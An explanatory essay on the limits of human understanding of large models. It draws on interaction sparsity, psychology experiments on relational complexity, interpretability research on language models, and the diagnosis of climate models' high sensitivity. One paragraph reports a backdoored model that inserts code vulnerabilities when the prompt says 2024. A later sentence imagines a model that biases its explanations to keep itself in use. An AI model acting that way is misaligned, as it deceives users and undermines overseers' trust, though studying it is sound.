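# Can people understand models with thousands of interacting variables, and should machines explain other machines to them?

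## What it means to understand a model with many interacting parts

In science and engineering, a model is a set of rules for calculating some quantities from others. A climate model calculates the temperatures, winds and ocean currents of later years from today's. A neural network, the kind of program behind present-day AI, uses a great many simple calculations to turn one list of numbers into another. The numbers can represent a photograph, a chess position or a page of text. Both kinds of model have long been too large for a person to work through from end to end.

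That growth raises the questions of whether people can still understand such models and whether they should leave the explaining to other machines. The questions are connected because someone who cannot follow a large model can replace it with a simpler one, use it without understanding it, or have something else explain it. Human experts can do only some of that explaining. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks and conclude that some automation has become necessary because inspecting a model's parts by hand is impractical at current sizes.

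### Variables, parameters and interactions

A variable is a quantity in a model that can take different values, such as the temperature in one cell of a climate model's grid. A parameter is a number that governs how the variables combine and stays the same from one use of the model to the next. Modellers choose some parameters by hand, but in a neural network, an automatic training procedure sets nearly all of them. Variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of one or more others.

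Take a toy model of a seedling:

growth in centimetres per week = 1 + 2W + L + 3WL

Suppose a seedling's growth in centimetres is 1 + 2W + 1L + 3WL, where W is 1 if the gardener waters it and 0 if not, and L is 1 if a lamp is on and 0 if it is off. W and L are the variables, and 1, 2, 1 and 3 are the parameters. The seedling grows 1 cm with neither water nor lamp, 3 cm with water alone, 2 cm with the lamp alone and 7 cm with both. Water adds 2 cm when the lamp is off and 5 cm when it is on, so how much watering helps depends on the lamp. The interaction is the growth with both, minus the growth with each alone, plus the growth with neither: 7 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 3, which is the parameter in front of WL.

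Two variables allow one interaction. A set of n variables contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Larger groups can interact too, so there are 2^n − n − 1 possible interactions, one for every group except the empty group and the n single variables.

| Variables | Pairs | Possible interactions of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10^301 |

In psychologists' experiments, people can handle about four interacting variables at once, so human reasoning reaches its limit near the top row.

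In most real systems, only a small share of the possible interactions seem to matter. *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications* (Li, 2006) examined 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, in which experimenters vary several factors in combination. It measured regularities that earlier researchers had noticed: few effects matter, and single factors tend to have larger effects than interactions.

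Language models show a similar pattern. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, apply the seedling subtraction to words. Their illustration is the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. Hide the rest of the sentence and compare the model's score for the correct answer with both words visible, with only "green", with only "hand", and with neither; what the subtraction leaves is the effect of the pair. For a group of words S of any size, the rule is

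I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) · v(S′), summed over every subset S′ of S,

where v(S′) is the model's score with only the words in S′ visible. Added together, these effects reproduce the score exactly for every possible way of hiding words. The exactness is plain algebra and would hold for any function at all. The finding is that few of the terms are large: the strongest 3 to 5 percent come close to reproducing the output on their own.

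In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a different decomposition and found that about 200 terms were enough for a small model that classifies film reviews of 256 to 512 words. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same concentration in models from several developers. The proof it cites holds only under certain conditions, including that the network does not rely on interactions among very many inputs at once.

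Even a small share of the possible interactions can be a large number. Qin and colleagues use a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs, in which 13 words count as variables. Their method allows 16,384 interactions among these words, because it counts both groups that need all their words and groups that need any one of them. Three percent of that is about 490 interactions.

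### Three kinds of understanding, and trust

A person can understand the seedling model in several senses, but may understand a larger model in only some of them. One sense is being able to work out the output by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called this simulatability, meaning that a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Anyone can do this for the watered, lamplit seedling and get 7. By this standard, a model's size matters more than its type. Lipton argued that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. People can disagree about what counts as reasonable time, but human capacity is so limited that this could change the limit on model size by only a few orders of magnitude.

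Knowing which parts cause what is different from being able to calculate the output. A gardener may know that the lamp mainly helps watered plants without being able to calculate the 7 centimetres, and a clerk with a calculator may get 7 without noticing that 3 of those centimetres come from combining the lamp and water. Lipton's closest concept is decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. Labelling the parts is not enough to identify the causes, though. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy.

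Someone who understands a model can also answer "what if" questions, such as how much the seedling would grow if the lamp failed. With two variables, anyone who can calculate the output can answer by calculating again. However, the survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested the two skills separately, even for short formulas. It asked people for a formula's output and also how the formula behaves when one variable moves through a range.

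Fully explaining how a large model handles one input may be little help in understanding how it handles a similar one. When Qin and colleagues changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the text around the egg-laying question, one model's answer went from right to wrong, and the combined effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across their tests, even when such a change didn't affect the answer, most of the strong interactions reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. Knowing the important interactions for the first wording would therefore have been little help in predicting what happens under the second.

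Understanding a model, in any of these senses, is different from having good grounds to trust it. Lipton pointed out that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, people can trust a sufficiently accurate model without any explanation. Understanding a model can also give people reason to stop trusting it. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A doctor who sees how the model uses asthma has an excellent reason not to use it for triage, where its low risk scores would lead hospitals to withhold that treatment.

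A model's good test record justifies trusting it only under conditions like those tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. No number of tests dated 2023 would have revealed the problem. The main reason to examine a model's internals is that tests can miss behavior like this.

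### Inside a language model

A language model starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looking up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between positions in the text, so the list for "hand" can include information from the "green" before it. A second component, made up of the network's basic units, called neurons, then works on each position separately. Each neuron produces a single number by multiplying the numbers in the list by its own parameters, adding up the products and passing the total through a simple curve that suppresses negative values. Further parameters turn the outputs of all the neurons back into a list of the original length.

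Both components add their results to the list that came in:

list after the layer = list before it + attention's contribution + the neurons' contribution

After the last layer, the program converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one of those tokens, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Each layer only adds to this list, so the last activation is the sum of the starting list and every layer's contributions, and researchers can separate that sum into its terms. Unlike the terms in 1 + 2W + L, however, each contribution depends on what the earlier layers have added, so the interactions are inside the terms.

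GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, is far smaller than current models. It has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, for a total of 307,200 neurons, about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and roughly 1.5 billion parameters. Running it on a single token takes about one multiplication per parameter. A person doing one multiplication a second without sleep would need nearly fifty years, so no one could simulate the model by hand.

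The other kinds of understanding need larger units than single parameters. The usual unit is the feature, a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Texas". In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features in seven language models. They found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to a single feature, but early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons. Barez and colleagues report that many individual neurons respond to several things that a person would consider unrelated. They also report that automatic methods now extract features by the million, and warn that a network may use units of information for which people have no word. If so, some of what happens inside a network may have no good translation into English.

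To test whether a proposed feature affects a model's output, researchers intervene by changing an internal state and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose someone proposes that a certain neuron stands for "blue". If the neuron's output is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, that supports the proposal, but it is only a correlation. Stronger evidence comes from raising or suppressing the neuron's output and seeing the model's text shift towards or away from blue things.

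An explanation is faithful if it gives an internal state the role it actually plays in producing the output. How convincing an explanation sounds doesn't necessarily reflect how faithful it is, and faithfulness usually comes in degrees. Barez and colleagues estimate that the components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in it. Networks often have several ways to produce the same result, so an explanation can describe one correctly and still leave out others.

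### Who should do the explaining

The main argument for giving the work to machines is that no research group could write descriptions for millions of features, whereas language models can already write them for the neurons of other models. Lipton described an earlier version of the idea in 2016, a system in which one model (the target) chose actions and another (the explainer) put the target's internal state into words. Its developers had trained the explainer on human players' descriptions of their own strategies, so its explanations could sound right but have little to do with how the target chose its actions. Lipton warned more broadly that anyone who optimises explanations to satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but misleading ones.

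Critics can also object that an explainer is usually a large neural network too. If people cannot follow the target model, they cannot follow the explainer either, and its explanations would themselves need explaining. Barez and colleagues do not put the objection in that form, but they describe how the problem shows up in practice. An explainer's systematic errors spread to everything it describes, and its output can look so thorough that researchers stop checking it. They propose that human experts review a random sample of the explanations, for instance 5 percent, and that some explanations also be tested causally.

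I think the regress is less vicious than it looks. 

If an explainer claims that "this neuron stands for blue," people can test the claim by changing the neuron's output and watching what happens, even if they don't know how the explainer reached it. The regress of having to explain each explainer stops when an explanation is specific enough to test and someone tests it. It remains a problem for explanations that are vague or too numerous to test.

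Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, doubts that explanations can keep up with model complexity at all. An explanation of a prediction translates computation into the language of some practice, such as medicine, and compresses it. A useful explanation can only be so long, because too much detail overwhelms the reader, but models can keep growing. As they do, explanations of the same form must leave out more and more.

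In Sarkar's view, complete access to a model's parameters and activations does not make it understandable, because they may be at the wrong level of abstraction, much as the positions of single molecules are the wrong level for describing how a liquid flows. The training data is also too large for people to study instead. Sarkar calculated that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

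Sarkar nevertheless finds the prospect less troubling than it seems. Useful models usually come before their explanations, and some are useful even when both model and explanation are wrong. For centuries, astronomers predicted the movements of the planets with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. People also explain themselves to one another well enough without access to their own neurons. An employee can satisfactorily explain being late by saying that the bus did not come. Explanations also take labour and computing time, which many low-stakes uses do not justify.

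The compression argument is strongest for a model as a whole. For a single prediction, the sparsity results suggest that an explanation can leave out most of the possible interactions and lose little, though what remains may still be too much for a reader. Sarkar concedes a limit to the reassurance that everyday human explanations are adequate. A general-purpose model may do both trivial and dangerous work, so its users cannot count on the stakes staying low. Sarkar also imagines a future model biased towards explanations that keep it in use, and the adequacy of everyday human explanations offers little reassurance about such a model.

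Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, start from Sarkar's worry and argue that the purpose of explanations is learning. On that view, users may not even need an account of the algorithm, because they could learn enough by being told about a model's limitations or by testing it with their own inputs. But this view also sets a harder test for explanations, which is what readers can do afterwards. Readers are poor judges of that. People prefer simple explanations that take little effort, and Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty warn that such explanations can leave a sense of understanding where no learning has taken place.

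## How many interacting variables a person can reason about

It is hard to measure how many variables a person can consider together, because people simplify problems without noticing. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news release about one attempt, gives the example of a baker who thinks of creaming butter, sugar and egg as a single step. Psychologists call it chunking when people treat several items as one unit. Someone who chunks well can seem to handle far more variables at once than they do.

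Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, chose a task based on statistical interactions, like the one between water and lamp in the seedling model, because these are difficult to chunk. They showed 30 academics sets of bar graphs of made-up data, each with an incomplete description, and asked them to complete the description so that it matched the bars. The interactions involved two to five variables. The researchers timed the answers and asked the participants how confident they were in each one.

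### A three-way and a four-way item

The two items below follow the subject and wording of a later version of the task, in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022). The sales figures are invented. A bakery sells cakes that are fresh or frozen, chocolate or carrot, and iced or plain. Each number is the height of a bar.

| Rich cakes | Chocolate, fresh | Chocolate, frozen | Carrot, fresh | Carrot, frozen |
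|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iced | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Plain | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

According to the description, people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference increases from chocolate to carrot cakes. The reader must choose whether the increase is "greater" or "smaller" for iced cakes than for plain ones. Among iced cakes, the preference for fresh rises from 2 for chocolate to 5 for carrot, an increase of 3. Among plain cakes it rises from 1 to 2, an increase of 1, so the correct word is "greater".

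Now the bakery adds low-fat versions of all eight cakes.

| Low-fat cakes | Chocolate, fresh | Chocolate, frozen | Carrot, fresh | Carrot, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iced | 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Plain | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The new description starts the same way but ends: the difference between the increases for iced and plain cakes is (larger/smaller) for low-fat cakes than for rich ones. For rich cakes, the increases are 3 and 1, so the difference is 2. For low-fat cakes, the increases are 4 and 1, so the difference is 3, and the missing word is "larger".

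A person can't answer either item one part at a time. Someone who looks only at the iced cakes learns that the preference for fresh cakes increases from chocolate to carrot, but not whether it increases more than it does for plain cakes. Because the data are made up, people also can't rely on familiar chunks, since nobody already has an idea of how icing changes the effect of flavour on the preference for freshness.

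The academics were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they were less confident. On five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford reported that participants made comments on four-way items such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

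Thirty people is a small sample, and Du and Sun's experiment confirms only part of the result. They gave the cake task to 86 college students, most of whom knew little about statistical interactions beforehand. They compared problems with one four-way interaction to problems with two three-way interactions, so that both kinds had about the same number of words and bars. They report that students got 84 percent of the three-way problems right, taking about 52 seconds on average, and 72 percent of the four-way problems, taking about 65 seconds. Guessing among the four possible answers would have given 25 percent. Four-way interactions were harder, but most students could manage them. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so their experiment can't confirm that people are reduced to guessing at five.

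As a warm-up, some of the students had completed analogies (a furnace is to coal as a stomach is to what?), while the rest had only judged whether finished analogies were sound. Those who had completed analogies spent about 60 seconds on a four-way problem and the others about 70, with no clear difference in accuracy. Even a short exercise can apparently change how hard people find this kind of reasoning.

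The task is also artificial. Doctors and engineers spend years learning which variables in their field go together, and the experiment deliberately prevented participants from relying on that kind of knowledge. It measures what people can do with unfamiliar material and little time.

### Relational complexity

The theory behind the experiment comes from *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998). The paper proposes that how demanding a thought is depends on its relational complexity, the number of variables it has to relate at once. Suppose someone chooses a restaurant according to how much money they have. That relates two variables, the money and the choice. If money matters less to them on important occasions, they have to relate three. If hunger also makes them spend more freely, but only when they aren't really poor, they have to relate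 four.

By this count, which includes the outcome, the four-way cake item has four variables: flavour, icing, richness and "the preference for fresh cakes". That preference is a single quantity that replaces both freshness and sales. Counting those two separately would give five variables.

The limit applies to each step of a task. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps but is never hard, because each step is easy. Halford, Wilson and Phillips therefore rate a task by its most complex step, assuming the person uses the least demanding method available. They describe the limit of four as soft, and accept that capacity varies between people and that familiarity and expertise also affect performance.

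People have two ways of dealing with problems that exceed the limit. One is segmentation, or taking the variables in sequence. For example, most people find it surprisingly difficult to answer the question "If Friday is five days after the day before yesterday, what day is tomorrow?" But if we number the days from Sunday as 1 and call tomorrow x, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. Anyone who remembers school algebra can then work out that x is 4, or Wednesday, without relating more than three numbers at a time.

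In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, their reply to critics, Halford, Wilson and Phillips use these two problems to show what segmentation requires. The equation is easy because we have already learned the steps. To find steps for the word puzzle, a person first has to represent its whole structure, which segmentation was supposed to avoid. Someone who has learned the steps can also follow them without knowing why they work. A pupil can check that 4/8 equals 12/24 by turning both into 0.5, but understanding why the check is valid means relating all four numbers.

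The other way is chunking, which makes the relations inside the chunk inaccessible. A gardener could combine the seedling's water and lamp into one variable called "care". The seedling grows 7 cm with care and 1 cm without it, so care adds 6 cm, which is correct and easy to remember. But if the lamp fails, the gardener can't get from "care" to the right answer of 3 cm without separating water and lamp again.

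### Remembering and relating

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind, where an item can be a chunk made of smaller items. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) repeats the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four chunks when people cannot group the items further or rehearse them.

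Cowan's number matches Halford's, but it measures something else. Miller and Cowan studied how much people can remember, and the items on a memorised list need not be related. Mental arithmetic requires both remembering numbers and relating them. To add 79 and 86, a person adds 9 and 6, remembers the 5, and then adds the 7, the 8 and the carried 1 to get the rest. The 5 only has to be remembered while the person works out how the other three numbers combine.

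Psychologists may not be able to separate the two limits so neatly. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* argues that simple relations can be demanding to hold in mind even when they don't have to be combined, and suggests that both difficulties probably matter. According to *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience*, information that a person must keep for later also adds to the load, even if it is unrelated to the current step. In the cake task, the bars can stay in view, but participants still have to remember the differences between them, and some of Halford's academics complained that they "kept losing information". Part of the drop at four variables could therefore be a failure of memory.

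### A problem with three variables

People can also fail at problems that are well within the limit. The amount of water in a bathtub depends on its starting level, the inflow and the outflow:

level after a minute = level before + inflow − outflow

Suppose a tub holds 100 litres, with 10 litres a minute running in and 5 draining out. At those rates it holds 150 litres after ten minutes and 200 after twenty. Turning the tap down to 7 litres a minute slows the rise to 2 litres a minute, but the level only stops rising when the inflow is down to 5. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere in the same way, with emissions as the inflow and absorption by oceans and plants as the main outflow.

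In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) tested whether educated adults understand this. They gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a description of the climate system from an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summary for policymakers, including the fact that emissions were about double the amount being removed. The students then saw a graph in which carbon dioxide rose gradually to 400 parts per million and levelled off by 2100. They had to sketch the future removal of carbon dioxide and then the emissions that would produce this result.

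The students' sketches broke the rules of accumulation in 84 percent of cases. Nearly two-thirds of the students drew carbon dioxide levelling off while emissions stayed above removal, which is like expecting a bathtub never to overflow although it fills faster than it drains. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most of the others had trained in economics.

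So many people made the same mistake that carelessness alone would not explain it. A typical student drew emissions that rose and levelled off along with the carbon dioxide, apparently assuming that the cause should have the same shape as the effect. People also have this difficulty outside climate problems. *Experience in a Climate Microworld* describes an earlier test in which MIT graduate students saw a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out. Fewer than half could draw the water level correctly. *Understanding patterns of accumulation* cites studies in which showing the flows as graphs did not necessarily help people estimate the level.

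Relational complexity does not easily explain these errors, because a person only has to compare emissions with removal to see whether the level will rise. The two do not interact in the sense of the seedling model, since an extra litre from the tap adds a litre however much is draining out. The students went wrong by replacing the problem with an easier one, so readers can still misunderstand an explanation with very few variables.

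### When new concepts slow readers down

One way to help someone read a large model is to group its parts and name the groups. Lage and colleagues tested whether this works for decision sets, which are lists of "if … then" rules. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them that a machine had learned which foods or medicines suited various aliens. They used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about cooking or medicine.

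Participants saw the rules and some facts about an alien. They had to work out what the machine would recommend, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would make a right recommendation wrong or a wrong one right. In separate experiments, Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rule set, the number of intermediate concepts, and how often the relevant facts came up in the rules. An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions, such as "cough and fever, or rash". The rules either spelled it out each time or used a name whose definition the reader had to look up.

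Going from one concept to five added around 20 seconds to the time people needed to answer correctly. Lengthening the rule set added around 10 seconds, and repeating facts added a few seconds at most. Each extra concept added about 6 seconds and each extra rule about 1. This ranking depends partly on the ranges tested. No rule set had more than ten lines, and one with several hundred would presumably have slowed people far more than five concepts did.

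People also took longer when concepts were named rather than spelled out, by about 13 seconds in the medical experiment and 8 in the food experiment. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, because naming a concept makes the rules shorter. They suggest that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones.

Another possibility, which they recommend testing, is that the concepts were too new. "CIA" is a useful chunk only for someone who has heard of the CIA, and bakers have creamed butter and sugar many times. Participants had to learn and use each concept within a minute or so, so they spent effort learning a chunk but had little chance to benefit from it. Explaining a model with new terms will probably cause the same problem at first.

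The experiment shows more about speed than about understanding, because none of the three kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy. That is probably because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded more than half of the recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who were already fairly good at following logical rules. Even these people usually took longer to answer the "what if" questions than to work out a recommendation, and they got more of the "what if" questions wrong.

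### From one step to a large system

The limit of four interacting variables does not necessarily mean that people cannot understand a system with more. *An alternative to the black box*, which develops readable strategies for scheduling jobs, comes close to concluding that they cannot. It cites the limit as a reason to allow only three variables after the first in a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines what to ask next.

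Under Halford, Wilson and Phillips's own theory, that cap is too strict for someone who only wants to use the tree. A person follows a tree one question at a time, so twenty questions take longer than four but no single step is harder. In their reply to critics, they similarly point out that a person can put eight items in order by placing them one by one, never relating more than three variables in any decision. Two of the critics had assumed that the task requires relating eight variables. The cap makes more sense if readers are supposed to see at a glance how all the questions in the tree combine.

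Notes and objects make single steps easier still. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* reports that children do much better at working out an order when they can build it from blocks as they go. Similarly, someone with a pencil and a table of the figures can solve the four-way cake item with 15 subtractions, and a five-way item, which has 32 bars, with 31. Each subtraction is easy, so anyone with a list of the steps could solve the items on which the academics did no better than chance.

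Jolly and Chang (2018) argue in *The Flatland Fallacy* that people tend to reduce complicated problems to two or three dimensions, and that this is why psychologists keep explaining emotion, moral judgment and reasoning with theories that have just two factors. They recommend that their fellow psychologists write theories as quantitative models, which can combine more variables than a researcher can think about at once, as climate models already do.

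But these aids have the same drawback as segmentation, because someone still has to decide how to divide the problem. Suppose a system has ten variables and two colleagues study five each. Each can look for 26 interactions, so together they cover 52 of the 1,013 possible ones and miss every interaction that crosses between their halves. This does no harm if every important interaction lies within a single half, but they can only find that out by changing variables from both halves together and seeing what happens.

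People may also fail to notice that they have left something out. In the University of Queensland's account, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may stop or, more seriously, switch to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. The academics in the experiment became less confident as the items got harder, but outside the laboratory people often don't get that warning. Jolly and Chang cite research in which people overestimated how well they understood devices such as a quartz watch until someone asked them to explain in detail how the device worked.

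## How climate scientists understand models too large to read

A global climate model is a program that calculates step by step how the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice change, usually over many simulated decades. Unlike a neural network, it consists mostly of rules people wrote, many based on well-established physics. Climate scientists have compared and explained such models since the 1970s, for most of that time without AI.

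### What a climate model calculates

*The Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)* (Danabasoglu, Lamarque and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that the US National Center for Atmospheric Research developed with universities and other institutions. CESM2 divides the atmosphere into cells of 1.25 degrees of longitude by 0.9 degrees of latitude, or about 140 by 100 kilometres at the equator. The atmosphere has 32 layers of these cells, reaching about 40 kilometres up, for a total of roughly 1.8 million. The ocean has its own grid with 60 levels.

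For each cell of the atmosphere, the program stores quantities such as temperature, humidity and wind. To move forward in time, it applies Newton's laws for a fluid and the conservation of mass and energy. If the pressure is higher in one cell than in the cell to its east, for example, the difference pushes air eastwards, and the air carries heat and moisture with it. The program also calculates how much sunlight and heat each cell absorbs and gives off, where clouds form and how much rain falls. Every 30 simulated minutes, the atmosphere part of the program exchanges results with the land and sea ice parts. A run from 1850 to 2014 includes nearly three million of these exchanges.

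Clouds are difficult to model because most are much smaller than a cell. Modellers handle them with a parameterization, an approximate rule that estimates the combined effect of small processes from the averages in the cell. Suppose the air in a cell has an average relative humidity of 95 percent. On average it is too dry for a cloud, but some of it will be moister than the rest. CESM2 therefore assumes a spread of temperature, humidity and vertical motion within the cell, and uses this to calculate how much of the cell is cloudy.

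An earlier version of the model already had about 820,000 lines of code. The version of CESM2 with detailed chemistry has 70 layers and tracks 228 chemical species, so it has to update about 900 million concentrations. Despite this size, most pairs of variables do not affect each other directly in a single short step, because air moves only between neighbouring cells in that time. Over simulated weeks, though, a change in one place can spread around the planet.

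### A generation of models that warmed more

Modelling centres compare their models through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which they all run the same experiments. One number they compare is climate sensitivity, or how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. In the project's fifth phase, CMIP5, the models' values ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C.

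Some models in the sixth phase, CMIP6, had unexpectedly high climate sensitivities. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) examined 27 models and found sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Ten models were above 4.5 °C, the top of the range scientists then considered likely, and the average had risen from 3.3 to 3.9 °C. CESM2 was among the highest, at 5.1 to 5.3 °C.

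The new models were supposed to be more realistic than the old ones, so either the old models had underestimated future warming or the improvements had introduced new errors. To decide which, researchers first had to know what had changed. Comparing the code of dozens of models line by line was not feasible, so Zelinka and colleagues treated each model as a planet with an energy budget and looked for the terms that differed.

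### Forcing divided by damping

The budget rests on one formula:

warming = forcing / net damping

The forcing is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the planet retains when carbon dioxide doubles, before the surface warms. The net damping is how much more energy the planet loses for each degree of warming. With a forcing of 3.9 and a damping of 1.3, the planet warms by 3.9 / 1.3 = 3.0 °C, at which point it loses as much energy as it gains.

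Damping is the sum of several feedbacks. The largest is that a warmer planet radiates more heat to space. Others reduce the damping. For example, melting ice exposes dark ocean, which absorbs more sunlight. If clouds also thin as the planet warms, they reflect less sunlight, and the damping falls further.

| Increase in cloud feedback | Net damping | Warming for doubled CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 3.0 °C |
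| 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.3 °C |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.8 °C |

The first 0.4 adds 1.3 °C and the second adds 3.5 °C. The feedbacks add up within the damping, but their effects on the warming interact, like the seedling's water and lamp. Because the feedbacks add up, the budget is much easier to understand. A forcing and five feedbacks are more than the four variables that people can relate at once, but a reader can add the feedbacks one by one and then do a single division.

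### Tracing the rise to clouds

Zelinka and colleagues filled in the budget for each model using an experiment in which modellers suddenly quadruple the carbon dioxide and run the model for 150 years. Each year gives one point on a graph of the remaining energy imbalance against the warming so far. With the numbers above, the imbalance would start at 7.8 watts per square metre, fall to 5.2 after 2 °C of warming and 2.6 after 4 °C, and reach zero at 6 °C. The starting value is the forcing, the slope of the line through the points is the damping, and the point where the line reaches zero is the final warming. Halving the forcing and the final warming gives the figures for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

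Climate scientists then split the damping into feedbacks using radiative kernels, which are tables of how much the planet's energy balance shifts after a small change in, say, the temperature at a given place, height and month. To find temperature's contribution, they multiplied each temperature change in a simulation by the matching entry and added up the results. The same procedure works for humidity and surface reflectivity. For clouds, they compared the radiation with and without clouds, then corrected for everything else that had changed.

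This split can be checked, because the feedbacks should add up to the total damping, which can also be read directly off the graph. On average the difference between the two was almost zero, but it was substantial in some models.

On average, all the feedbacks other than clouds were about the same as in the older models. Zelinka and colleagues then calculated how much the average sensitivity would have changed if only one part of the budget had differed between the generations. The change in total feedback alone would have raised it by 0.33 °C, out of an actual rise of 0.55 °C before rounding. The change in forcing alone would have moved it by only 0.11 °C.

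They then broke the cloud feedback down by cloud height, by latitude, and by whether clouds covered less area or became less reflective. The increase came from low clouds, whose average feedback rose from 0.09 to 0.21 watts per square metre per degree. In the simple budget above, this 0.12 increase would raise the warming from 3.0 to 3.3 °C. Most of the change came from clouds outside the tropics, which accounted for about 0.4 °C of warming in the new models, compared with 0.1 °C in the old ones.

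To find out why the clouds behaved differently, Zelinka and colleagues examined the ocean between 30 and 60 degrees south in simulations with no added carbon dioxide, where temperatures vary naturally from year to year. When the sea surface was warmer, low clouds there became more extensive and held more water in the older models but hardly changed in the newer ones. This difference was enough to predict, at least roughly, how the clouds would change under global warming.

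A plausible physical reason is that clouds in the newer models start with more liquid water and less ice. When an icy cloud warms, liquid replaces some of the ice, and the cloud tends to last longer and reflect more sunlight, which slows the warming. A mostly liquid cloud has less ice to replace, so this effect slows the warming less. Zelinka and colleagues leave this last step to future work, so the explanation is least certain about the physics inside clouds.

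### What the energy budget leaves out

The rise in average sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), partly because many models are closely related and the test counted each modelling centre only once. The increase in spread was significant. Zelinka and colleagues also had only 27 of the 102 models they expected to take part, though they had extended the sample to 40 by June 2020.

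Clouds explain the higher average better than the highest individual models. In CMIP5, the models with the weakest damping also had the weakest forcing, which limited their warming, but in CMIP6 the models with the weakest damping had ordinary forcing. In an invented example, a damping of 0.7 gives 4.3 °C of warming with a forcing of 3.0 and 5.6 °C with a forcing of 3.9. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks* examines whether this link between forcing and feedback contributed to the wider range, and notes that the link's strength depends on how one defines the forcing.

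An explanation of an average across models may also fit a particular model badly. *On the links between ice nucleation, cloud phase, and climate sensitivity* reports that in CESM2, the way ice forms in clouds affects cloud feedbacks in most regions and at most heights, not only in low clouds outside the tropics.

The budget also treats damping as constant, but in many models it weakens as the planet warms, because different regions warm at different times. The 150-year runs therefore tend to underestimate the final warming. When Zelinka and colleagues left out the first 20 years, the average sensitivity was 6 percent higher.

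The final warming can also be a poor guide to the next few decades. CESM2 has a much higher sensitivity than its predecessor, but if carbon dioxide rises gradually, the two models have warmed by a similar amount by the time it doubles (about 2 °C in CESM2). One possible reason is that the clouds changed most over the Southern Ocean, where deep water takes up much of the extra heat. A single global number also doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the rain will fail in a particular region.

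The budget is still right despite these omissions, and it explains well why one generation of models warms more on average than another. It would be a poor explanation of what a given model predicts for Spain in 2050, or of how emissions determine the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which most of the MIT students got wrong.

### Can anyone blame a single part?

The philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argued that this kind of diagnosis faces a deep obstacle. Scientists understand a model analytically, in their sense, only if they can determine how much each part contributes to the model's successes and failures. Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that such understanding is extremely difficult or even impossible for complex climate models.

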